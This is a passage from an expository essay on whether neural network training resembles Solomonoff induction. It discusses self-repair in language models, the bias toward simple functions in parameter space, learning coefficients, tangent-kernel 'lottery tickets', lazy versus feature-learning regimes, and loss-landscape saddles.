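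Part of that 70% involves no backup. McGrath and colleagues found that some late layers lower the score of the preferred word, and that they lower it less when an earlier layer has raised it less. Suppose one layer adds 1.0 to the score and a later layer subtracts 0.6 in response. Removing the first layer also removes the later layer's reduction, so the score falls by only 0.4. A researcher would measure 60% repair even though the model has no second copy of the first layer's function. In the actual model, these smaller reductions accounted for more of the compensation at greater depth, and for nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32.

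Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on ordinary text across several model families, removing single attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer. They measured repair as the actual change in the score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in every model size and family they tested, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The same head could get almost no repair on one word and more than full repair on another, so that removing it improved the prediction.

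Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalization alone. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the whole internal signal by a measure of the signal's size. Removing a head tends to make the signal smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to a small number of erasing neurons, which differed between prompts. This is hard to reconcile with a single permanent backup program.

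Even a true backup would not be a rival hypothesis. If two programs in a Bayesian mixture always make the same forecasts, no amount of data changes the odds between them, so as far as evidence goes they are one hypothesis. A rival in a mixture gains probability when the leader predicts badly, whereas a backup steps in when another component's output is missing, within a single run of the model and without any change to the network's weights. The backup also couldn't do the task alone, because it reads from the same earlier layers as the component it replaces and writes to the same later ones.

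Someone who thinks the network holds competing hypotheses could reply that a backup is rarely an exact copy. If it gives a different answer on unusual inputs, it is a rival for at least that step of the computation. The objection is fair, and the self-repair experiments can't settle it because they measure how much of the original score comes back, not whether the two components would ever disagree. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that self-repair has a more mundane origin. Gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, so a network that tolerates breakage does better.

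### How spare weights favor simple functions

Redundancy supplies the best argument for connecting neural networks to Solomonoff induction, although it seems to make them less alike. Simple functions need fewer parameters, and the rest can vary without changing the function. More parameter settings therefore produce a simple function than a complex one, much as Solomonoff induction gives more weight to simpler hypotheses.

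Suppose the weights of a network take up N bits in total, and a certain function fixes k of them and ignores the rest. The other N − k bits can take any values, so 2^(N−k) of the 2^N possible settings compute this function. Its share of all settings is

2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^(−k).

With N = 20, a function that fixes 5 bits has 32,768 settings and one that fixes 12 bits has 256, so a setting chosen at random is 128 times as likely to give the first function. In general, a function that fixes k bits has probability 2^(−k). This is the same rule as Solomonoff's prior, with k in place of the program's length, although no one built a preference for simple functions into the network. Adding bits that both functions ignore doesn't change their probabilities, because 2^(−k) doesn't depend on N. On this account, a larger network can therefore have many more settings without becoming more likely to produce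 complicated functions.

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a talk in which Lucius used this to explain why deep learning generalizes. In his explanation, weight settings play the role of programs. A fit to the data with fewer arbitrary details has exponentially more settings, so a uniform prior over settings favors simple fits before any data arrive. If training then finds settings that fit the data without distorting these proportions too much, the result is a very rough approximation of Solomonoff induction. Lucius presented this account as deliberately oversimplified, with a lot of hand-waving.

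A follow-up, *From SLT to AIT* by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, works out the mathematics for an idealized learner. It starts by weighting all programs of one fixed length equally, instead of giving short programs a higher weight. A short program still gets more total weight, because one can pad it to the full length with arbitrary bits, and each padded version counts as another program that does the same thing.

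The step to networks replaces counting with volume. Let a learner average the forecasts of all settings of the weights, starting from a uniform prior and updating by Bayes' rule. Let V be the volume of all the settings, and V_ε the volume of those whose forecasts match a particular function f to within ε bits on every possible input. After n examples,

the learner's total loss ≤ f's total loss + nε + log₂(V / V_ε).

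The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's mixture, except that the settings close to f take the place of a single program. The last term, which replaces the program length ℓ, is the number of bits needed to single out f among the settings to the chosen precision. Unlike most results about generalization, the bound doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones.

### What the argument leaves open

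One gap is that the bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and Goodfire doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a prior over programs. Showing that a network's prior is nearly as good as Solomonoff's would require showing that every program has a reasonably short description in the weights. According to Goodfire's post, this is likely false for arbitrary designs. It may be true for designs that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but proving this turned out to be harder than expected.

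Kaarel breaks the same problem into two unsolved steps, using circuits of simple logical operations instead of programs. First, choosing uniformly among all circuits up to some size would have to resemble choosing with a preference for simple ones, which could fail unless one sets up the problem carefully. Second, a standard prior over weights would have to resemble that uniform choice of circuits. Kaarel expects many combinations of network design and prior to generalize badly, so a sound argument should not apply to all of them.

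The other gap concerns training. Gradient descent starts at one setting and takes small steps, rather than averaging over all settings or drawing one at random. Dmitry argues that what such a search can find matters more than volume does. Parity is the standard example. Suppose each input is a list of 20 bits, and the label records whether an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are on. There are 2²⁰ possible subsets, about a million. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right one, which can be found quickly with linear algebra.

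A guess at a parity rule that is wrong about even one bit is correct on exactly half of all inputs, and any guess short of the complete rule does no better. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal to follow, and networks struggle to learn large parities even though the rule has a short description. Dmitry claims more generally that a solution is learnable only if a series of intermediate solutions, each a small change from the one before, connects it to a typical random start. Lucius agreed with this criticism.

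### The learning coefficient

Real weights vary continuously, so it isn't obvious how to count the bits that a function fixes. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, has a way to do it. Take a setting of the weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most c. As c shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

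V(c) ∼ c^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the permitted extra loss multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the weights takes λ more bits with each halving. A low λ means that the weights don't need much precision.

An example with two weights, a and b, is enough to show what it measures. Both weights range from −1 to 1, and the loss is zero when both are zero.

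| Loss | Role of the weights | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | both must be near zero | 0.008% | 1 |
| a² | b is idle | 1% | 1/2 |
| (ab)² | either one near zero is enough | 5.6% | 1/2 |

If every direction affects the loss, λ is half the number of weights, as in the first row. The third row describes a unit with input weight b and output weight a whose output should be zero. Setting either weight to zero achieves this, so the zero-loss settings form a cross instead of a single line. The exponent is the same as in the second row, but the volume has an extra logarithmic factor, which explains the larger share. Duplicated neurons and idle units also lower λ by adding directions in which the loss stays flat.

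Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how λ enters Bayesian learning. After n examples, the posterior probability of a region around a solution depends mainly on

n × (average loss) + λ log n,

where a lower total means a higher probability. Compare a simple solution with a more accurate one whose loss is lower by 0.01 per example but whose λ is higher by 20. At 1,000 examples the better accuracy is worth 10 and the complexity costs 138, so the simple solution wins easily. The two draw level at just under 20,000 examples, and from then on the accurate one wins. This is how Solomonoff's mixture behaves when a longer program overtakes a shorter one, except that here the penalty for complexity keeps growing slowly with the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, and that gradient descent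 need not find the settings with the highest posterior probability, though they regard the theory as a useful guide in practice.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volumes themselves instead of the exponent. They found that networks which had overfitted their training data, and so generalized badly, occupied smaller regions, as the argument predicts. For Pythia 31M, a trained language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance of drawing a near-identical model from the starting distribution at one in 10^360,000,000. This is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which seems to suggest little redundancy. But the number is higher partly because training moved the weights away from their usual starting range, because only near-identical behavior qualifies, and because the method tends to underestimate volumes. The result therefore doesn't rule out a lot of redundancy, but it isn't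 evidence that most of the weights are idle.

### Does training find functions in proportion to their volume?

The objection from search would be much weaker if gradient descent reached each function about as often as random sampling would. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported early evidence of such a match for two variants of SGD. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) then made a much larger comparison.

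In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones, and was tested on 100 more. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data perfectly. They trained the network a million times from different random starts, stopped each run when it made no training errors, and recorded which function it reached.

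Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit all 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so the team instead sampled a million times from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes randomly drawn networks of infinite width. The results matched closely. Average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random sampling. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each. For these common functions, the probabilities under training and random sampling typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The team found similar but often looser agreement for other training algorithms, other network designs, and data such as clothing pictures and film reviews.

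This is impressive, but it is a correlation between two distributions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, went further by changing the prior and observing the effect on training. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible lists of seven bits, and measured a function's complexity K by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. The probability that a random network computes a given function falls roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. These two trends cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Without that prior, almost every function that fits the data would be complicated.

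The researchers weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which pushes this type of network into a chaotic regime. They trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. With the weaker preference, networks that fitted the training data perfectly did much worse on the test inputs when the target was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this preference could no longer offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Training with SGD didn't make up for the weaker preference, which is good evidence that the prior explains much of the generalization in these small networks.

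The match gets worse on harder tasks. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), repeats the comparison for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs. Overall accuracy was similar for training and random sampling, but the two succeeded on different pictures. Random samples got two of the test images wrong about 75% of the time, while trained networks got the same two wrong about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that the prior alone is not enough to explain generalization. The close match found earlier requires the weights in all layers but the last to stay near their starting values, as they do in very wide networks of the standard kind. The best evidence for sampling by volume therefore comes from networks that hardly change their internal features, which is also where the kernel reading is strongest.

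Direct sampling has also given mixed results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other. One drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalized worse than trained ones. The other used methods from molecular physics on much larger training sets and found that, often, most of the weight settings that fitted the data well generalized at least as well as carefully trained networks.

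Pakman and colleagues studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations it has visited often, which lets it reach very rare ones. The estimates are calculated from how much the algorithm had to reduce the chance of visiting each combination. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore matter more when there is more data, although 600 images is still a small training set.

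In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simple setting, guessing weights at random until a network fits the data generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. If extra width added only bits that every function ignores, it would leave all the 2^(−k) shares unchanged and guessing would do no worse. So extra width does more than add ignored bits, at least in that setting, and gradient descent handles it better than guessing does. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They defend a weaker claim, that the chance of ending up in a whole low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume.

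### A mixture across networks and a mixture within one

Even a perfect match between training and random sampling would be a fact about the networks that training might have produced. In the experiment with even and odd digits, each of the million runs ended at one labeling of the 100 test images. About half of them reached the same function, which makes a single error. We can give this function a weight of one half and divide the rest among the 912 others, but those weights describe the collection of runs. A network that ended at the most common function doesn't also contain the others.

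Someone who kept all million networks, averaged their forecasts and reweighted them as new data arrived would have a mixture like Solomonoff's, in which a network that had lost influence could regain it by predicting well. Someone who kept only one network would have to train it further, changing its weights so that it computed something else. Goodfire's error bound is for a learner that averages over all settings of the weights, so it doesn't cover a single trained network.

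A harder case comes from Mingard's thesis. One set of networks started from such a wide range of weights that individual samples from the matching Gaussian process misclassified 41% of the test digits. Averaging the samples reduced the error to about 10%, close to the trained networks' 9.8%. Each trained network predicted roughly what the whole mixture of samples would, but this does not establish that the network contains the mixture.

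An average of many functions is a single function. For a Gaussian process, a formula computes the average by combining the training labels according to how similar each training image is to the new one, without evaluating any of the sampled functions. A network can likewise arrive at the same answer without containing the averaged functions. Forecasts as good as a mixture's are therefore no evidence that the network holds separate programs, each with its own weight.

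Kaarel sketches something closer to a mixture within a single network, based on work by Dmitry and others on networks that learn group operations, such as addition on a clock face. In this picture, the trained network sums the outputs of many small circuits. Each circuit is only slightly better than chance at picking the right answer, but the errors mostly cancel in the sum. Kaarel compares this to the stage of Solomonoff induction that runs all the surviving programs and combines their forecasts.

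These circuits do run side by side in one network, which the volume argument can't show. But none of them could do the task alone, so they aren't candidate programs in the sense required by the separate-candidates reading. Kaarel also expects training to select circuits that cover one another's weaknesses, which would mean that a circuit is selected for what it adds to the others rather than for how well it predicts.

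## The case for kernel behaviour

Random sampling best predicts the results of training when a network's internal features hardly change. The kernel interpretation uses this condition to explain how large networks learn. Under this interpretation, extra weights help because they add more fixed features.

### A linear model inside the network

Let f(x, θ) be the output of a network with weights θ for an input x. Training changes the starting weights θ₀ by some amount Δ. If the change is small,

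f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·Δ.

Here ∇f(x, θ₀) lists the slopes of the output, one for each weight, and the dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding the results. Take f = ab with a = 2 and b = 3. The output is 6, and the slopes are 3 and 2. Adding 0.1 to both weights gives an approximate output of 6.5, while the exact output is 6.51. Adding 1 to both gives 11, while the exact output is 12. The error in each case is the product of the two changes.

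The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) stress in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. It turns a network with n weights into a linear model with n fixed features. Each feature is the slope of the network's output with respect to one weight, and it can depend on the input in a complicated way. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) write out these features for a network with one hidden layer in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. The feature for an output weight is the output of its hidden unit. The features for that unit's input weights are the inputs, scaled by the output weight and by the slope of the unit's non-linear function. The linear model uses both kinds of feature, so it does more than retrain the last layer.

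Suppose now that the output for a training input x′ is too low by e, and that training takes one step on that example alone, with half the squared error as the loss. Each weight changes by η × e × its slope at x′. The output for any other input x then changes by

η × e × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the network's output for another. If the slopes stay fixed during training, so does K. The trained network's output for a new input is then its output before training plus a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and each training example, so the network predicts by similarity to the training examples.

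This gives the kernel reading a simple explanation of why surplus weights help. Fitting the training examples becomes a set of linear equations, with one equation per example and one unknown per weight. If there are enough independent features, an exact solution exists, and the squared error of a linear model has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. A smaller network has fewer features, and Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training will then generally stop at a local minimum, even if a better solution exists further away. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that a model whose output doesn't depend on most of its weights may be unable to fit the data however many it has.

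### Why very wide networks barely move

A change to the output of a wide network can come from tiny changes to a great many weights. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of N hidden units and divides by √N, which keeps the starting output at a sensible size because random contributions mostly cancel. The slope for a typical weight is then about 1/√N. If one weight per unit moves by 1/√N in the helpful direction, the output changes by

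N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1.

With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only 0.01. The linear approximation's error is roughly the square of each movement, divided by √N and summed over the units: 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1% of the change in the output. With a million units, the error falls to 0.1%. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, under this kind of scaling, the network behaves exactly like its linear approximation in the limit of infinite width.

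Dividing by N instead of √N makes each slope about 1/N, so every weight has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is. The units change a great deal, and the linear approximation fails.

Chizat and colleagues showed that the scale of a model's output matters more than its width. For any smooth model whose starting output is zero, multiplying the output by 1,000 makes training lazy, even if the model is small. The original model then has to produce only a thousandth of the target, so its weights need to move very little. Width leads to laziness because the usual way of scaling random weights has the same effect, so an overparameterized network isn't lazy just because it has extra weights.

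### Tickets in the tangent space

In 2021 Wentworth used this approximation to propose a new kind of lottery ticket. The random starting weights determine the tangent space, which is the set of all functions of the form f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·Δ. Each function in that set is a ticket. Training searches for a Δ that fits every example, and because there are more weights than examples, many tickets fit. On Wentworth's account, SGD effectively picks one of these at random.

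The proposal avoids the main problem with treating subnetworks as tickets, which is that a mask changes what the remaining units compute. The network can learn to recognize dogs if some weighted combination of the slopes responds to them, even if no single neuron does at the start. Gradient descent can find that combination without cutting any connections.

Gradient descent solves the linear equations in many small steps, even though a single step along the first gradient would not. One commenter objected that the first gradient doesn't point to a good solution. If the data contain one example of one kind and a hundred of another, it mostly reduces error on the common kind. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the proposal, because as training fits the common examples, their errors shrink and the rare example comes to dominate the later gradients.

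Wentworth's version meets two requirements for a Solomonoff-like mixture that subnetworks did not meet. Every candidate is a complete rule from inputs to outputs, and training doesn't damage the candidates it passes over, because the features stay fixed. If the data change, gradient descent can return to a function it had left.

But the network has only one Δ at a time, so it computes one function from the tangent space and gives no weight to the others. The slopes do have adjustable coefficients, but a single slope usually can't do the task. A lazy network is also the kind of sum described in the earlier example, where a useless candidate can gain influence by cancelling another's interference.

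The same mathematics can also support the case for redundancy. As the width grows, the kernel approaches the same function for every random draw of the weights. Two very wide networks therefore have practically the same features, and neither gains an advantage from its random draw. Extra weights only bring the kernel closer to its limit, much as a larger sample gives a more accurate average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger networks do better because they hold more tickets.

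### Which ticket does training pick?

A model with two weights, f = θ₁ + θ₂, is enough to test the claim about random choice. If the target is 1, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). The slope of f with respect to each weight is 1, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes.

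- From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5).
- From (0.6, 0), it ends at (0.8, 0.2).

In both cases, training ends at the fitting pair nearest to the starting weights. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give this as a general rule for linear models in which all weights have the same step size. The starting weights determine which pair training reaches, so the only randomness is in how those weights were drawn.

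Training doesn't select a single candidate either. If the two candidates are "θ₁ produces the whole output" and "θ₂ produces the whole output", selecting one would mean ending at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither run does. In the second run, θ₂ starts at zero and ends up producing a fifth of the output, although it predicts no better than θ₁. A Bayesian mixture would keep the ratio between the weights of two equally good candidates fixed, and a candidate that started with zero weight would stay at zero. Gradient descent on the linear model keeps the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ fixed and lets their ratio change.

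### When a collection of networks matches a posterior

Training a model many times from different random starts has a Bayesian interpretation under certain conditions. If each run draws θ₁ and θ₂ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, training always brings their sum to 1, while their difference keeps the spread it had at the start. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because under this prior the sum carries no information about the difference. In both the trained models and the posterior, θ₁ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5.

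The agreement fails if training moves the weights in different proportions from the prior. For example, if θ₂ stays at its random starting value and only θ₁ trains, θ₁ ends at 1 − θ₂, which has mean 1 and variance 1. Every run still fits the data, but the runs no longer follow the posterior distribution.

The same issue arises in wide networks. The function f₀ that an infinitely wide random network computes is a draw from a Gaussian process, whose kernel, Σ, records how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together. Lazy training on the squared error then leads to

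f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their labels. If K and Σ are the same, this formula turns draws from the prior into exact draws from the posterior. That is the case when only the last layer trains. When every layer trains, K also includes the slopes of the earlier layers, and Chizat and colleagues note that it is a different kernel from the one based on the output layer alone. The average over many runs is still what a Gaussian process with kernel K would predict, but the spread around that average is not, in general, the posterior spread for either kernel.

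Researchers who study lazy training often subtract the starting output, so that f₀ is zero. In the wide limit, every run then ends at the same function. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the close match between training and random sampling that Mingard and colleagues measured and that Wentworth relied on for the claim about random choice.

### How lazy are image networks?

One commenter on Wentworth's proposal suggested testing it directly by finding the best function in the tangent space and checking whether it does as well as ordinary training. Someone replied that researchers had done this, and that the kernels generally did worse, "but not by a lot", on problems that weren't especially hard.

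Chizat and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy. They made two standard image networks seven or eight times wider and trained them on CIFAR-10 photographs, both normally and with the output scaled up by ten million, which makes training almost perfectly linear. Scaling reduced accuracy on new images from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for ResNet-18. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%, so the linearized networks performed poorly even for linear models.

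Linearity probably accounts for only part of the accuracy gap in these numbers. The linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, although in principle they had more than enough weights to fit them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some combinations of weights affect the output so little that gradient descent takes extremely long to use them. They also cite a linearized network designed to avoid this problem, which reaches 77.4%. This is still about 12 points below the normally trained VGG-11, though the two results come from different set-ups.

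The lottery ticket experiments are evidence against very lazy training. Frankle and Carbin's procedure keeps the weights that are largest after training and removes the rest with a mask. If each weight had moved by only a hundredth of its typical size, nearly all the largest weights at the end would have been the largest at the start, and the mask would contain little information about the task. But untrained networks classify handwritten digits far better than chance when masks from trained networks are applied to them. The weights must have moved enough during training for their final sizes and signs to carry a lot of information.

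Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the size of the starting weights controls the amount of feature learning. In their simplest model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient β is the difference of two squared weights, u² − v². Suppose the only training example requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Gradient descent from large starting weights ends near β = (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. From tiny starting weights, it ends near (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and does not use the first input.

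The difference comes from the squares. If c = u² and g is the rate at which raising c would reduce the loss, then u changes at a rate of 2u × g and c at a rate of 4c × g, so each positive part of a coefficient grows in proportion to its current size. When the parameters start tiny, the second input has a larger g, so it grows faster and removes the error before the first has grown noticeably. If they start large, training needs only a small relative change, and the difference in growth has little time to compound.

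This is closer to the Bayesian rule than anything in the lazy regime, since a Bayesian mixture also updates its weights by multiplying them. The resemblance is partial, because g still depends on the error of the whole model.

Sparse solutions can be learned from far less data. To learn a rule that uses 5 of 1,000 inputs, training from small weights needs on the order of 5 × log(1,000) ≈ 35 examples, while the kernel solution needs on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants. But tiny weights also make training slow, because gradient descent can't move from zero and moves slowly near it. Woodworth and colleagues report that the standard starting weights for deep networks are at the edge of the kernel regime, which may be a good compromise between generalizing and training quickly. In their analysis of a model that multiplies two matrices, laziness depends on the size of the starting output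 times the square root of the width, so a wide enough model can be lazy even if its starting output is close to zero.

A network can also become lazy partway through training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training images for 800 passes through the data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and hardly at all after about 200. Ten images are very few, but a similar pattern would fit Frankle and colleagues' finding that subnetworks of larger networks match the full network only if their weights are taken from slightly after the start of training. On this account, the network would first build its features and then combine them almost linearly.

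### Pretraining and fine-tuning language models

Forum discussion has grown more doubtful about the approximation. In the comments on Arike's 2023 essay, one person doubted that the approximation applies to the latest language models, because network designs have changed so much. Another replied that it already does substantially worse than ordinary training in plain fully connected networks, so the case against it doesn't depend on newer designs.

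For pretraining, the evidence supports these doubts. A transformer with L layers keeps a running signal, to which each layer adds its output. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared scaling these additions in proportion to 1/√L and to 1/L. In their simplified calculation, the ratio of the part of a layer's update that the linear approximation misses to the part it captures shrinks like 1/√L under the first rule and stays constant under the second. Very deep models therefore become lazy under the 1/√L rule but not the 1/L rule.

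They tested both rules on language models with about 1.5 billion weights, excluding the weights that convert between words and internal signals. A lower loss means the model predicts the next word better.

| Model | Loss, 1/√L rule | Loss, 1/L rule | Average task accuracy, 1/√L rule | Average task accuracy, 1/L rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 2.326 | 2.286 | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| 179 layers | 2.417 | 2.330 | 50.1% | 54.3% |

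The 1/L rule, which is less lazy, performed better in both cases, and by a larger margin in the deeper model, as the theory predicts. Some of the gain may instead come from the 1/L rule keeping the best learning rate the same at different depths. Under the 1/√L rule, the deepest model's scaling factor was 1/√179, or about 0.07, so even that model was probably not completely linear.

Theorists still study pretraining with fixed kernels, largely because these make the mathematics manageable. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls the fixed kernel a restrictive assumption. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) uses kernel methods to derive how fast a transformer's error falls as computing increases. It acknowledges that the rate may differ if the kernel adapts to the task, and that this can probably happen in transformers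 with realistic settings.

Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on a narrower task, is much closer to linear. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They phrased each task as filling in a blank, so that a film review might continue with "It was great" or "It was terrible". A kernel computed from the pretrained weights performed at least 90% as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On 8 of them, fine-tuning also behaved like a kernel method.

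The bar for that second result was fairly low. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay within a chosen distance of its starting value. Results varied a lot between tasks. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% against 89.0% for fine-tuning on one set of film reviews, but only 56.0% against 80.3% on sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a good prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, so the model needs only a small adjustment.

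Engineers can make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to RoBERTa-base on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. A moderate penalty reduced the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy barely changed, from 79.7% to 79.6%. A penalty five times as strong reduced the distance only slightly more, to 1.06, and lowered accuracy to 74.6%. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer trains further.

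So tangent-space tickets may describe fine-tuning reasonably well, at least for small models and simple classification. But this tangent space surrounds the pretrained weights, so its usefulness is not evidence that a language model's random starting weights offered equally good tickets.

### What a linear model cannot build

The linear approximation leaves out the products of changes to different weights, which can make one part of a network depend on another. In the induction circuit, for example, each of the two parts helps only if the other is present. Let a and b be the strengths of the two parts, and let f = ab be their joint effect, with a target of 1. If both strengths start at 0.01, the slope of f with respect to each is also 0.01, so the linear model would have to raise each strength by about 50 to reach the target. In the real model, each has to rise by only 0.99, and raising both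 by 50 would give an effect of about 2,500. The linear model fails here because it keeps the slopes fixed, while each part actually becomes more useful as the other grows.

In the wide lazy limit, individual neurons compute the same functions after training as before. This makes it hard to explain why pretraining helps with later tasks, because hidden units left unchanged by pretraining would be no better a starting point for a new task than random ones.

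*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that saying lazy networks learn no features is too simple. It defines features instead as statistical relations between data points, which do change during lazy training. This is a reasonable point about the word "feature", but the products are still missing. The paper accepts that in a lazy network with one hidden layer, the signals leaving that layer stay random and fixed.

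Some networks seem to start training in the lazy regime and later leave it. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) recounts a 2023 interpretation by Kumar and colleagues, in which the network first fits the data with its initial features, like a kernel method, and later learns features that suit the task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes work that finds a continuum between the lazy and feature-learning regimes, where a network's position depends on the size of the starting weights in each layer.

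Feature learning also changes what selection could mean in Wentworth's version. Every small gradient step is nearly linear, so it can count as a choice among the functions in the tangent space at the current weights. That space stays the same throughout training in a lazy network, but it changes slightly with each step in a network that learns features, so training may reach a function that was not in the original tangent space.

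## The case for an easier loss landscape

A linear model with enough features can't get stuck at a poor solution, but most networks change their features as they learn and can get stuck. On the landscape reading, extra weights make this less likely by adding paths to lower loss that a smaller network lacks. This explanation doesn't require candidate programs in the random starting weights or features that stay fixed.

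### Minima, saddles and basins

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each weight. Gradient descent moves downhill and stops only at a critical point, where the slope is zero in every direction. A critical point is a local minimum if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a global minimum if no change of any size does. A critical point is a saddle if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that minimum.

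The loss a² − b² has a saddle where both weights are zero. If b starts at exactly zero, gradient descent converges to the saddle. Otherwise each step multiplies b by 1 + 2η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, b grows from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1 in 190 steps. Saddles therefore tend to delay training rather than end it, though the delay can be very long.

### How splitting a neuron opens a way down

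Splitting a hidden unit into two copies that divide its output weight between them doesn't change the network's function. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved that if the smaller network is at a critical point, the larger one has lines of critical points where it computes the same function. They presented these lines as a problem because training can become very slow near them. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli and colleagues use the same result to explain why large networks train well. A minimum in the smaller network can be a saddle in the larger one, with new downhill directions that they call escape dimensions.

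A network with a single hidden unit illustrates this. Let its output be (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², and let the right answer be 1 for each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the network is right on every input except (0, 1), where it outputs 0, so the total squared error is 1. Changing w₂ to δ raises the error to 1 + 6δ² + 3δ⁴, mainly because the outputs for the last two inputs move away from 1. Changing w₁ doesn't reduce the error either. The network is stuck at an error of 1, which is the lowest a single unit of this kind can reach.

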